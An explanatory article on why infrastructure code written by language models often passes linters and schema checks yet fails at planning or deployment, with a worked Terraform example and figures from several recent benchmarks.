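# AI-written infrastructure code that passes static checks but fails on deployment

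## What infrastructure code is and how it reaches production

Infrastructure code is text that describes servers, networks, permissions and other cloud resources so that a tool can create them. An engineer who needs a server from Amazon or Google can fill in forms on the company's web console, or write the same choices in a file and have a tool make the requests. *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?*, an introduction by HashiCorp, which makes the most widely used of these tools, gives the usual reasons for preferring a file: a team can keep its history, share it, and reuse it for the next server.

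Language models now write many of these files. A file can pass every check that only reads its text and still fail when the tool tries to create the infrastructure it describes, because it names a field, value or software package that does not exist or does not apply. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, treat successful deployment as the main measure of quality, arguing that a file that will not deploy has no practical value, however correct its syntax.

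### Describing a result instead of the steps

Most infrastructure code is declarative, meaning that the file describes the desired result and the tool works out the steps. A procedural script for three web servers would create a network, wait for its ID, and then create three servers inside it. Running the script again would create three more, for a total of six. A declarative file lists one network and three servers. The tool compares this description with what already exists and makes only the changes needed to match it, so a second run changes nothing. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform Language Documentation*, the order of the parts within a file generally doesn't matter either, because Terraform uses the references between them to work out which must come first.

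Such a file contains fairly little logic. Nearly everything in it is a name or value whose meaning the cloud provider defines, and the file works only if the provider accepts each one.

Three forms of infrastructure code recur in research on language models. One is Terraform, a HashiCorp tool with its own language. It works with many clouds, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud, and records the resources it manages in a state file.

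CloudFormation is AWS's own tool and works only with AWS. Its files, called templates, use JSON or YAML, two general formats for structured text. According to AWS's *Welcome* page for CloudFormation, the tool creates and deletes all the resources in a template as a single unit, called a stack. Zhang and colleagues chose CloudFormation for their experiments because deleting the stack removes everything after a test, whereas a failed Terraform deployment can leave half-built resources that someone has to remove by hand.

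Kubernetes runs applications across a group of machines called a cluster. Each application runs in containers, which package a program with whatever it needs to run. Users describe the state they want in files called manifests, usually written in YAML. A manifest might specify three copies of a web application. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the system then starts three copies, keeps comparing the actual state with the wanted one, and starts a replacement if a copy fails. Terraform, by contrast, acts only when a person or another program runs it.

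### Providers, resources, arguments and schemas

A minimal Terraform description of a server, cut down from an example in HashiCorp's *Configuration Syntax*, looks like this:

```hcl
resource "aws_instance" "example" {
  ami = "abc123"
}
```

The code Terraform uses to create an AWS server is in a plugin called a provider, not in Terraform's core program. The provider turns the contents of the file into calls to the cloud's API, the interface through which programs send instructions to the cloud. *IaC-Eval* (Kon, Liu and colleagues), a benchmark of 458 infrastructure tasks for language models, reports that Terraform has more than 4,000 providers.

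A resource is one unit of infrastructure, such as a server or a private network. The block above declares one resource and gives it two labels. The first, `aws_instance`, is the resource type and has to match a type that the AWS provider defines. The second, `example`, is a name that can be almost any word the author chooses.

Inside the braces, an argument assigns a value to a name. Here the argument is `ami`, which sets the ID of the disk image the server starts from. An argument is called a "property" in CloudFormation and a "field" in Kubernetes. Research papers often use "attribute", though HashiCorp prefers to keep that word for values that files can read but not set, such as a server's `id`.

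A schema is the published list of resource types, fields and value types that a cloud provider or platform accepts. Every Terraform resource type has one, AWS publishes schemas for CloudFormation, and Kubernetes publishes its own in an API reference. Schemas change between versions, so an argument that is valid in one release of a Terraform provider may be missing from another. A Terraform file can specify which provider version it needs. Taken together, the schemas are too large for any engineer to memorize. Kon and colleagues count more than 200 services on AWS alone, and a single service may need several resource types. Amazon's message-delivery service has four, according to Zhang and colleagues.

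### The order of checks

Infrastructure code usually goes through a series of checks before it affects real users, starting with the quickest. Terraform is the example here.

Formatting is the first step and does the least. HashiCorp's *terraform fmt command* describes a command that rewrites a file's layout, such as its indentation and spacing, to match a standard style. The command reads only the text and never contacts the cloud.

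A linter checks code against a list of rules about likely mistakes and bad habits. The common linter for Terraform is TFLint. Its AWS add-on has more than 700 rules, many of them meant to catch code that might fail on deployment. The rules are installed with the linter, so it normally doesn't need to contact AWS, but TFLint has an optional "deep checking" mode that calls the AWS API.

Schema validation compares the file with the schemas. HashiCorp's *terraform validate command* covers the correctness of names and value types, so this step includes a type check, such as whether an argument that takes a number has been given one. The command reads the schemas from provider plugins, which must be downloaded to the local machine beforehand. It does not call the cloud's API. HashiCorp considers it safe to run automatically every time an author saves a file.

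Formatters, linters and offline schema validators are static checks, which read the code without contacting the system it will run on.

Terraform contacts the cloud to produce the plan, which is a preview of what a deployment would do. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform by default reads the current state of any existing resources, compares it with the configuration, and proposes a list of changes without carrying them out. If a colleague changes something in the same account before the plan is applied, the real effect may differ from the preview.

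During deployment, the tool calls the cloud's live interfaces to create or change resources. Terraform's command for this is `terraform apply`. According to HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?*, Terraform waits for approval of the plan, then performs the operations in order of dependency, handling unrelated resources in parallel. AWS receives the actual request for a new server only at this point, and can refuse it. Kon and colleagues note that deploying even simple configurations may take minutes to hours.

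A successful deployment shows that the cloud accepted the requests, but not that the new server does its job. The team checks that by observing the server in production, the environment that real users depend on. They look at the running system's logs, error rates and response times and, in Kubernetes, at the status that the system keeps up to date for each object.

CloudFormation and Kubernetes have their own counterparts to most of these steps.

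| Step | Terraform | CloudFormation | Kubernetes | Contact with the cloud or cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | `terraform fmt` | `rain fmt` | general YAML tools | None |
| Lint | TFLint | cfn-lint | separate linters | Normally none |
| Schema validation | `terraform validate` | cfn-lint | field validation by the cluster's API server | Kubernetes only |
| Plan | `terraform plan` | change set | `kubectl diff` | Yes, but changes no running resources |
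| Deployment | `terraform apply` | creating or updating a stack | `kubectl apply` | Yes |

Kubernetes is the exception in the third row because, since version 1.25, the cluster itself can check for unrecognised or duplicate fields when it receives a manifest. A check that contacts the cloud can still be limited. CloudFormation's `validate-template` command calls AWS, but AWS's *Working with CloudFormation templates* warns that the command verifies only the JSON or YAML syntax and ignores the values of a resource's properties.

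Researchers also stop testing at different stages of this process. Zhang and colleagues check the format, then the schema, then deploy the code. Kon and colleagues stop at the plan, because deploying hundreds of programs would take too long, and then test whether it matches what the user asked for. A program that counts as correct in one study might not in the other, so readers need to know which checks the code had to pass to interpret a success rate.

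### Software that arrives by name

A server with only an operating system is seldom useful, so infrastructure code often has to install other software on it too. Much of that software comes from package registries, which are public stores such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). The command `pip install requests` downloads whatever PyPI holds under the name `requests`, along with the packages it depends on, and installs them all. A bare command like this identifies the package only by name. Anyone can open an account on PyPI or npm and publish a package under a name that isn't already taken.

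Install commands often sit in a build file, such as a Dockerfile, which lists the steps for assembling a container. These run while the container is being built, before any deployment. Install commands also sit in start-up scripts, which a new server runs when it first boots. AWS calls the text of such a script "user data". AWS's *Run commands when you launch an EC2 instance with user data input* gives an example that installs a web server, the PHP language and a database on EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual servers. The script runs as root, the account with full control of the machine. AWS treats the text as "opaque data" and leaves the server to interpret it. If a command fails, the error message goes into a log file on the server, and an engineer has to connect to the server to read it.

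Terraform fetches code by name too. Before the first plan, it downloads the providers that the file lists under addresses such as `hashicorp/aws`.

### A file with four faults

A language model writes a file by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, based on its training and the text so far. It has no list of real names to consult unless someone supplies one. Names in infrastructure code follow regular patterns, so the model can choose a name that fits the pattern even if no provider defines it. Researchers call such an invented name a hallucination. Kon and colleagues point out that public examples of infrastructure code are scarce compared with those of general-purpose languages and that cloud services keep changing, both of which probably make the problem worse. In one of their examples, GPT-4, a model from 2023, made up an entire service component.

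The following Terraform file is meant to create one small virtual server in AWS's Paris region, with some software on it. It contains four faults of the kind a model might introduce.

```hcl
provider "aws" {
  region = "eu-west-3"
}

resource "aws_instance" "web" {
  ami               = "ami-0123456789abcdef0"
  instance_type     = "a1.large"
  automatic_backups = true

  user_data = <<-EOF
    #!/bin/bash
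    pip install <package-that-does-not-exist>
  EOF
}
```

The `aws_instance` resource type has no `automatic_backups` argument. The invented name looks familiar because some of AWS's database resources have backup settings, such as `preferred_backup_window`.

The machine-image ID in this example has the right form, the prefix `ami-` followed by seventeen hexadecimal digits, but no image has that ID. A real ID can also fail if it is used in the wrong region. AWS's *Copy an Amazon EC2 AMI* explains that each image belongs to a single region and that a copy in another region gets its own ID, so an ID that works in Virginia will not work in Paris.

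The server size `a1.large` exists, and AWS's *Find an Amazon EC2 instance type* lists it among the sizes offered in one Ohio zone. The example assumes that AWS does not offer it in Paris. Such gaps are common. An undated cloudonaut blog post, *Worldwide availability of EC2 instance types*, counted only nine server families that AWS offered in all its regions, and `a1` was not one of them.

The start-up script installs a Python package that is not on PyPI. The angle brackets in its name mark a placeholder, and PyPI does not allow them in package names. In a file that a model had actually written, the name would look ordinary.

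## Why linters and type checks accept code that cannot be deployed

An ordinary run of Terraform's static checks finds one of the four faults in the example file, the invented argument. AWS rejects the image ID and the server size during deployment. The missing package causes an error only after the deployment succeeds.

### The four-fault file, check by check

| Fault | Where it surfaces | What the engineer gets |
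|---|---|---|
| `automatic_backups = true` | `terraform validate` | An error that names the argument |
| An image ID that no image has | `terraform apply` | `InvalidAMIID.NotFound` from AWS |
| `a1.large` in Paris | `terraform apply` | An error from AWS about an unsupported value |
| A package that is not on PyPI | The server's first boot | A message in a log file on the server |

The formatter, `terraform fmt`, has no complaint, because the file's syntax is correct.

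TFLint can reject a server size that doesn't exist anywhere, such as `t1.2xlarge`, the example given for its AWS rules. `terraform validate` and `terraform plan` both accept that size, and the deployment then fails. But `a1.large` is a real size that is missing only from some regions, including Paris, so checking it against a general list of sizes doesn't catch the error. An ordinary TFLint run also accepts the image ID, though the optional mode described in TFLint's *Deep Checking* would catch it by looking it up in AWS.

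Next, `terraform validate` checks the file against the AWS provider's schema and rejects it because the schema has no argument called `automatic_backups`. The image ID, server size and start-up script all pass because they are strings, as the schema requires, even though the script contains the invented package. Once the engineer deletes the backup line, the file passes validation but still has three faults.

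The plan does contact AWS, but mainly to read resources that already exist. This server doesn't exist yet, so Terraform copies the image ID and size into the preview unchanged and lists one server to add. An engineer can make Terraform look up an image at this stage by adding a data source, a block that reads information from the cloud, but the example file has none.

During deployment, AWS rejects the request for the server. AWS's *Error codes for the Amazon EC2 API* lists `InvalidAMIID.NotFound` for an image that doesn't exist and advises the user to check the region. The engineer substitutes a real image and tries again, and AWS then rejects the size. The error code that seems to fit best is `InvalidParameterValue`, which covers invalid, unsupported or unusable values. AWS might report the two faults in the other order, but the engineer will probably need a separate attempt to find each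 one.

With a real image and an available size, Terraform reports a successful deployment, but the server lacks its software because `pip` fails to find the package when the start-up script runs. In *How to fail aws_instance creation if user_data fails to run to completion*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, one user asks how to make the deployment fail when the script does. Another, nhw76, doesn't think it is possible. AWS and Terraform treat the server as alive once it is in the "running" state, which can happen before the script has finished.

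By default, CloudFormation also moves on as soon as the server exists, according to AWS's *Use a CreationPolicy to Wait for On-Instance Configurations*. AWS's *CreationPolicy attribute* describes a setting that makes CloudFormation wait for a specified number of success signals, up to a time limit, before it marks the server as complete. The start-up script has to send the signal, and only if the installation worked. Without this setting, a missing package can't make the deployment fail.

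### Form and existence

A type restricts the form of a value, but as the image ID shows, a value can have the right form without referring to anything. This is the most general reason why static checks miss faults. AWS returns `InvalidAMIID.Malformed` for an ID with the wrong form and `InvalidAMIID.NotFound` for a well-formed ID that matches no image. An offline checker could find the first error with a simple pattern, but it would need a current list of every image to find the second.

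Such a list would soon be out of date, because owners withdraw old images. Zhang and colleagues use an outdated image ID as their example of a fault that passes linting and fails on deployment. A model could easily produce one by repeating a once-correct ID from an old tutorial. Whether an ID works can also depend on the account, because AWS may return "not found" for an existing image if the account's own rules don't allow its use.

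A check that looks at one value at a time will accept values that are valid individually but don't work together. For example, AWS's error list includes a server size that the chosen image doesn't support, and a server whose security group (a set of firewall rules) and subnet (a section of a private network) belong to different networks.

### Text inside text

Infrastructure files often contain programs or documents in other languages, such as start-up scripts, and the checker for the outer file treats these as plain text. AWS limits a start-up script to 16 KB and requires a shell script to begin with `#!`. A check of the outer file could confirm that a script meets both requirements without testing whether any of its commands will work. Some tools look up package names in a registry, but none of the Terraform checks above does.

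Permission policies raise the same problem. On AWS, a policy is a JSON document that lists which actions a user or program may take, and a Terraform file often includes it as a string. A checker that only confirms the string is valid JSON will accept a policy that permits an action AWS has never defined.

A linter can even raise an error about a script without examining the commands in it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one of the most common cfn-lint errors concerned a CloudFormation function that inserts variables into text. Models tended to wrap it around start-up scripts that had no variables, and cfn-lint flagged the function as unnecessary.

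### Values that do not exist yet

Some values are missing from the file because the cloud has not created them yet. The following block puts the wrong ID in its last argument:

```hcl
resource "aws_instance" "web" {
  ami                    = "ami-0123456789abcdef0"
  instance_type          = "t3.small"
  vpc_security_group_ids = [aws_subnet.main.id]
}
```

The argument needs security group IDs, but the code supplies the ID of a subnet that the same file creates. Both kinds of ID are strings, so the types match. A person who saw the actual value would notice the mistake, because subnet IDs start with `subnet-` and security group IDs with `sg-`. But AWS chooses the ID when it creates the subnet. Until then, Terraform uses a placeholder, which the plan shows as "(known after apply)".

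HashiCorp's *References to Named Values* says that Terraform tries to check the types of such placeholders but may not detect incorrect use until the deployment fails. In this example, AWS will already have created the subnet by then. If a data source depends on an unknown value, Terraform also has to delay the lookup from the plan to the deployment.

Provider developers leave this gap on purpose. HashiCorp's *Terraform data concepts* advises them, in most cases, not to return an error when they meet an unknown value during validation. Terraform always runs the validation again once it has the real value. If providers rejected unknown values, they would also reject correct files, since most infrastructure code of any size uses the ID of one new resource in another. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) points out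 that permission policies have this problem too, because they must name the exact identifiers of resources that don't exist yet.

### Schemas that are loose, missing or out of date

Schema validation caught `automatic_backups` because the schema for an AWS server has a fixed list of arguments. Other schemas are less strict. Terraform users often package their files as a module, a reusable unit with its own inputs, and an input can be an object with several named parts:

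```hcl
variable "server" {
  type = object({
    size = string
  })
}
```

Suppose a model calls this module with `{ size = "t3.small", automatic_backups = true }`. The module's type definition has no attribute called `automatic_backups`, but Terraform accepts the value anyway. According to HashiCorp, the module can use only the attributes that its type definition names. The server deploys without an error, but there are no backups. For a user who wanted backups, this is worse than a failed deployment. Tags, the free-form labels that people attach to cloud resources, carry a similar risk. A tag can have almost any name, so a setting that a model puts among the tags by mistake becomes a label with no effect.

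The checker has no schema for some code. Python programs that call AWS directly usually use boto3, AWS's official library, which builds its service methods while the program runs, using description files for each service. Its source code therefore contains no definition of `start_instances`, the method that starts a stopped server, and a type checker allows any method name, including the nonexistent `start_instance`. Python raises an error only when it reaches that line, which may be in a part of the program that seldom runs. The type checker can reject the invented name if engineers install stubs, which are separate files that list the methods and their argument types.

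A checker may also use a strict schema from the wrong version. HashiCorp's *Error Unsupported block type* describes a block called `inference_accelerator`, once part of the definition of a container task on AWS. Version 5.99.1 of the AWS provider accepts the block, but versions 6.0.0 and later reject it. A file containing the block can therefore pass on an engineer's laptop that has the older version and fail in a deployment system that has the newer one.

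This can happen without anyone deciding to upgrade. HashiCorp's *Resolving Unsupported attribute argument Error in Terraform* traces such errors to files that don't strictly limit the provider version, which lets the next `terraform init`, the command that downloads providers, install a release that has removed or renamed an argument. The four-fault file sets no limit. Models are especially exposed to version changes because they learn from examples written for many releases. Khan and colleagues note that a single field that changed between versions can ruin an otherwise good example when a model reuses it.

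### Conditions that exist only in the account

A correct file can still fail because of the account it runs in. AWS has an error code for each of the usual causes. `InstanceLimitExceeded` means the account has reached its quota, the maximum number of servers it may run at once. `UnauthorizedOperation` means whoever is running the deployment lacks the necessary permission.

Name collisions are the third common cause. AWS returns `InvalidKeyPair.Duplicate` if a new login key has the same name as an existing one in that account and region, and `InvalidGroup.Duplicate` if a new security group has the same name as an existing one in that network. A file that creates a key called `deploy-key` may work the first time and fail when a colleague deploys a second copy. No offline check could predict this failure from the file's text, which is the same both times.

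Tests in a clean account will mostly miss these failures. Zhang and colleagues deployed their templates in a sandbox account with AWS's default quotas and no existing resources. This makes the comparison between models fair, but collisions with older resources could hardly occur. A busy company account would cause some collisions, though it might also prevent other failures, because a template that expects an existing network would find one there.

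### The later-failure rate

Since every check leaves some faults for later, a useful measure of a check is how often the code that passes it fails afterwards. The later-failure rate is the probability of a later failure, given that the code has passed the check:

$$P(\text{later failure} \mid \text{check passed}) = \frac{\text{files that pass the check and fail later}}{\text{all files that pass the check}}$$

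The later-failure rate, the share of passing files that fail on deployment, can be high even when a check rejects most bad files. Suppose a model writes 1,000 files, of which 300 would deploy and 700 would not. A schema check accepts all 300 good files and rejects 560, or 80%, of the bad ones. The other 140 bad files also pass, so 140 of the 440 passing files, or about 32%, fail on deployment. An engineer who knows only that the check catches 80% of bad files might underestimate this risk.

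The share of accepted files that fail later depends heavily on how many files were bad to begin with. If only 100 of the 1,000 files were bad, the same check would reject 80 and accept the other 20 along with 900 good files, so about 2% of accepted files (20/920) would fail later. A rate measured on one model's code may therefore not hold for a better model or easier tasks, even with the same check.

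Adding a second check of the same kind may not lower the failure rate. If the 560 rejected files all had invented arguments and the 140 others had nonexistent image IDs, another schema checker would reject the same 560 files and the rate would stay at 32%. Only a check that uses different information, such as AWS's current list of images, could lower it.

A check can also slightly raise the later-failure rate by rejecting code that would have worked. The format check in Zhang and colleagues' experiments rejected some templates for having too many spaces inside brackets, which don't change the YAML's meaning. If the check in the example wrongly rejected 30 of the 300 good files, 410 files would pass and the later-failure rate would be 140/410, or about 34%.

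In practice, people usually ask the model to correct rejected files instead of discarding them. A corrected file may still have other faults, as the four-fault file does once its backup line is gone. Suppose the model fixes the invented arguments in all 560 rejected files, but 60% of these files also have a fault that the schema check can't find. All 1,000 files now pass, and 476 of them fail on deployment (the original 140 plus 336 corrected files). The corrections produced 224 more working files, but the later-failure rate rose from 32% to about 48%.

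A later-failure rate means little unless the reader knows which check the code passed and at which later stage it failed. Zhang and colleagues found that 42.7% of templates that had passed a schema check failed at deployment. A server whose start-up script fails would normally count as a success by that measure, because the deployment itself succeeded.

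## How often generated infrastructure code fails, and at which stage

GPT-5.4, one of the newer OpenAI models that researchers have tested, wrote Terraform files that passed the plan stage on the first attempt 77% of the time in one 2026 study and 62% in another. Success rates for live deployment are lower, at 21% to 30%, but they are for models released in 2024 and early 2025. The rates vary with the tasks, the wording of the request and the final check that the researchers ran.

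### IaC-Eval and its reference solutions

In 2024, Kon and colleagues published IaC-Eval, a set of 458 AWS tasks that took 1,720 hours of work. Each task combines a request in plain English with policy rules that describe the acceptable answers. Terraform first tries to produce a plan from the model's file. A policy tool then compares the plan with the rules, an intent check that tests whether valid code creates what the user asked for. In one task, the rules accept any connection time limit between 1,800 and 3,600 seconds.

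GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models, at 19.36%, and the smallest version of Meta's CodeLlama scored lowest, at 1.97%. GPT-4 scored 86.6% on EvalPlus, a Python programming benchmark. The intent check lowered the infrastructure scores by rejecting roughly half of the programs that Terraform had accepted.

These models are long out of date, and the benchmark also had faults. Each task comes with a reference solution, meant as an example of a correct file. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) ran these solutions in *IaC Generation with LLMs* and found that 89% passed `terraform init` but only 59% completed a plan. The problems included syntax errors, references to missing files, and outdated settings. A few solutions may have worked in 2024, before the AWS provider changed.

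The broken solutions did not lower GPT-4's score of 19.36%, because that score depends only on the plan and the policy rules. But the rules for 117 tasks also contained mistakes or rejected legitimate designs that differed from the reference solution, and Nekrasov and colleagues had to correct them.

They then tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the repaired benchmark. They used a cloud emulator, which is software that imitates AWS's interfaces on a local machine, instead of AWS. Of the 458 files, 288 failed Terraform's own checks, 46 failed the intent check, and 124 (27.1%) passed both. The median failed file had two errors, and the worst had 17.

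### Deployments to a live AWS account

Zhang and colleagues went a stage further and deployed the code. They built their benchmark, DPIaC-Eval, from about 900 public CloudFormation templates, keeping only those that passed cfn-lint and deployed successfully in a test account, some after repairs. This left 153 tasks covering 58 AWS services, and each task has at least one answer known to work. The templates average 155 lines and seven resources, compared with 42 lines and four resources in IaC-Eval.

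The six models were GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and two DeepSeek models. On average, their first attempts deployed successfully in 24.6% of tasks, ranging from 20.8% for o3-mini to 30.2% for Claude 3.5. Success rates fell sharply with difficulty, from slightly more than half for the best models on the easiest tasks to an average of 12.8% on the hardest.

Zhang and colleagues report that 42.7% of syntactically correct templates failed on deployment, but they don't give the underlying counts or say whether the figure covers only first attempts or also the corrected versions that models wrote after seeing an error. If it covers only first attempts, about 43% of all templates must have passed the static checks, since 57.3% of 43% is about 24.6%, the average success rate. That is plausible, because schema errors were the largest group of errors for nearly every model. If it covers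 every round, a template that failed four times would count four times, and the figure would describe attempts instead of tasks.

A template that deploys may still not be what the user wanted. For 51 randomly chosen tasks, a cloud engineer listed the resources and settings a correct answer needed, and the researchers checked each model's last template for them. On average, 58.8% of templates had all the resources, 40.5% had all the settings, and 25.2% had both. Claude 3.7 did best, with both in 16 of the 51 tasks, and GPT-4o did worst, with 11, but this gap is too small to rank the models. The engineer's lists came from the reference templates, so a sound design that differed from them could have failed this check.

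Pass rates for security were lower still. Zhang and colleagues ran Checkov, a tool that checks infrastructure code against a long list of security rules, on the templates that had deployed. Only 8.4% passed every rule that applied to them (9.0% in another passage of the paper). Including templates to which no rule applied raises the figure to 20.2%.

On average, though, 75.3% of the individual rules passed. The two results are compatible because a single failed rule fails the whole template. If each rule had an independent 75.3% chance of passing, a template checked against nine rules would pass them all about 8% of the time.

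A template can fail Checkov without being dangerous. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) lists the rules that generated files broke most often. The top two require a storage bucket to send event notifications and to copy its contents to a second region. Many buckets need neither. An 8.4% pass rate therefore means that someone should review the other 91.6% of the templates, not that all of them could be broken into.

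### Better models fail later

*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) reduced IaC-Eval to 186 tasks and updated them for version 6 of the AWS provider. The resulting benchmark, IaC-Eval v2, records failures at `terraform validate`, the plan and the intent check separately, but does not deploy the code. Jouini tested GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small model run on a local graphics card. Each model wrote one file per task, without access to documentation or error messages.

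| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files written | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Fail validation | 28 | 76 | 144 |
| Fail the plan | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Fail the intent check | 28 | 18 | 9 |
| Pass all three | 116 (62%) | 77 (41%) | 26 (14%) |
| Validated files that fail the plan | 14 of 158 (9%) | 15 of 110 (14%) | 7 of 42 (17%) |
| Validated files that fail the plan or the intent check | 42 of 158 (27%) | 33 of 110 (30%) | 16 of 42 (38%) |

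Each file counts once, at the first check it fails. For GPT-5.4, 28 files failed validation and 158 passed. Of those 158, 14 failed the plan, and 28 of the remaining 144 failed the intent check because they created something other than what the rules required. So 9% of the files that passed validation failed later if the plan is the last check, and 27% failed later if the intent check is included.

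The small model failed more than twice as often as GPT-5.4 overall, but it had far fewer late failures. Most of its files never got past validation, so it is unknown whether they would also have failed the plan. A better model gets past validation more often, and its remaining faults show up at later checks. Jouini calls this failure promotion.

If a team switched from the small model to GPT-5.4, total failures would fall from 160 to 70, but failures after validation would rise from 16 to 42. Validation would catch only 40% of failures, down from 90%. The share drops because GPT-5.4 makes fewer of the mistakes that validation can find, not because validation has become worse.

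A validated file from GPT-5.4 is still no more likely to fail later than one from the small model. The later failure rates are 27% for GPT-5.4 and 38% for the small model, but the small model has only 42 validated files, so this difference could be due to chance.

Retries can also shift failures to a later stage. In Jouini's tests, GPT-4o had 27 validation failures and 9 intent failures when it made a single attempt with documentation. When it could look up documentation and correct its errors, validation failures fell to 8, but intent failures rose to 14.

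### Late failures that the benchmark caused

Some of the late failures in IaC-Eval v2 are due mainly to the test setup rather than the model. Several tasks involve Lambda, AWS's service for running short programs, and need a zip file of the program's code. The setup doesn't include one, so the plan fails. In one of Jouini's experiments with GPT-4o, seven tasks failed for this reason.

The intent check had a similar problem. GPT-4o still failed 14 tasks at this check after its retries, but none of those failures was clearly the model's mistake. Jouini reran the 14 tasks, this time showing the model the policy rules, and 11 passed. The rules for those 11 required particular labels, such as `example` for a bucket, that the request had never mentioned. The other three failures also came from the benchmark. Two sets of rules contradicted themselves, and one checked for a value in the wrong place.

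Jouini gives no such breakdown for GPT-5.4. If the model failed all 21 of the same tasks for the same reasons, those would account for half of its 42 late failures, and the other 21 would be about 13% of its validated files. The true late-failure rate on these tasks is probably between 13% and 27%.

Permissions look like a weakness. With documentation and retries, GPT-4o passed 56% of the 25 tasks about IAM, the AWS service that manages permissions. It passed at least 83% in each of the other six service groups that Jouini reports. Jouini attributes the low score to the JSON policies embedded in the Terraform files and the chains of resources that depend on them.

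### Missing values

Vargas and colleagues also ran `terraform validate` and then `terraform plan`, but found many more failures at the plan stage. They used 17 tasks from IaC-Eval about storage, encryption keys and private networks. Each of seven models answered every task 30 times across six versions of the prompt, producing 510 files per model. Among the three large models, the plan failed for 11.5% of the files that had passed `terraform validate` from Claude Opus 4 (47 of 410), 24.4% from Gemini 2.5 Pro (98 of 401) and 26.9% from GPT-5.4 (117 of 435).

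For GPT-5.4, this is three times the rate in Jouini's study. Most of the failures had one cause. Of the 413 plan failures across all seven models, 346 were due to a variable without a value. A typical case would look like this:

```hcl
variable "key_name" {
  type = string
}
```

The block declares a variable for the name of a login key but gives it no value. `terraform validate` accepts this because files often leave such values for the user to supply. `terraform plan` needs the value and stops if nobody has provided it. Vargas and colleagues ran `terraform plan` automatically, with no file of values, so every such variable caused a failure.

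Nothing in this block is invented. The model may have had no way to determine which key the user wanted, and a person could fix the problem by typing in a name. Across the seven models, 413 of 2,132 validated files (19%) failed the plan. Excluding failures caused by missing values leaves 67 (3%). The lower figure is a minimum, because a plan that stops at a missing value doesn't show whether the rest of the file would have worked. Other causes included incorrect function calls, which accounted for 25 of GPT-5.4's failures and 19 of Gemini's.

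The prompt caused many of the missing values. In half of the runs, Vargas and colleagues gave the models an example of a secure configuration to follow. The example was modular and used variables, and the models copied this structure without giving the variables default values.

| Validated files that fail the plan | No example in the prompt | One example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 of 206 (3%) | 41 of 204 (20%) |
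| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 207 (14%) | 68 of 194 (35%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 of 220 (16%) | 82 of 215 (38%) |

The number of files that passed validation hardly changed, so a team that checked only validation would have missed the damage. With an example to copy, however, the two weakest models, CodeLlama 13B and Magicoder 7B, produced more files that passed validation and more that passed the plan.

The failure rate at a later stage can be misleading on its own. CodeLlama 13B had the lowest plan failure rate of the seven models, at 6% (8 of 132 validated files), but 378 of its 510 files had already failed validation. Overall, 24% of its files reached a working plan, against 71% for Claude Opus 4.

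Missing values were also the most common error in Zhang and colleagues' live deployments, making up 14.7% of all errors. The missing value was usually a login key, a private network or a subnet. The generated templates often relied on these already existing in the user's account, which would be reasonable in an ordinary company. The test account was empty, so a template had to create the network itself to succeed. Sometimes the request had left out a necessary detail, such as the email address for notifications.

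Terraform reports a missing value at the plan stage, but with CloudFormation, Zhang and colleagues found this fault only when they asked AWS to create the stack, so it counted as a deployment failure. Some of the templates behind the 42.7% figure would therefore have failed a Terraform plan, so that figure can't be added to a plan failure rate from another study. A 9% failure rate at the plan stage also doesn't mean that 91% of validated files would deploy, because some faults, such as a nonexistent image ID, appear only later.

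A model can also fill the blank with a guess, an error Zhang and colleagues call an arbitrary default value. For instance, the template names a login key that does not exist, and AWS returns an error. This type made up only 1.2% of errors, but an invented value is harder to spot than a blank because the file looks complete. A benchmark that scores only successful deployment counts both as failures, although an engineer would much rather have the blank.

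### Working plans for the wrong infrastructure

*Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest success rate at the plan stage. About 90% of the generated files passed `init`, `validate` and `plan` on the first attempt, and 97% to 99% passed after one round of correction.

Two features of the design probably helped. The researchers took 300 tasks from IaC-Eval, repaired the reference solutions, and dropped tasks whose solutions still couldn't produce a plan, which would have removed tasks that no model could pass. The model also wrote a structured specification of resources, connections and settings before turning it into Terraform.

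Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the file described the right infrastructure. They rewrote each request to sound as if it came from a customer who doesn't know the technical terms. For example, a precise instruction about routing users between copies of a database became a complaint that the database was slow for users in other regions. They then allowed the model up to 15 yes-or-no questions. A second model played the user and answered them from the reference solution.

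The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 65% structural similarity to the intended infrastructure with five questions chosen by the researchers' own method. This score compares the resources and the connections between them. The model reached 32% on a stricter score that requires resources and settings to match exactly. More questions helped, at least for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, whose structural score rose from 49% with five questions to 55% with 15.

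The 65% and 32% are similarity scores, not the share of files that were right. The requests were also deliberately vague, which made a close match difficult, and some of the files that differed from the reference might have satisfied a real customer. Still, the method of choosing questions affected how well the result matched the user's intention, while every method had about the same success rate at the plan, so that rate didn't distinguish the better files from the worse ones. This fits with failure promotion, where once nearly all files pass the plan, the remaining mistakes are mostly ones that only an intent check or a person can find.

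### Changes to existing code

Most of these benchmarks involve writing a new file, but engineers often need to change existing infrastructure. Coding agents, models that can edit files and run tools, now do this work in public projects. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines changes that agents such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Devin proposed on GitHub. Agents created new infrastructure more often than people did, but in only 34.0% of cases.

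*Multi-IaC-Eval* (Davidson, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on editing existing files in Terraform, CloudFormation and the AWS Cloud Development Kit (CDK), which converts programs written in general-purpose languages such as Python into CloudFormation templates. The evaluation ended with a linter and Checkov, without running a plan or deploying the code.

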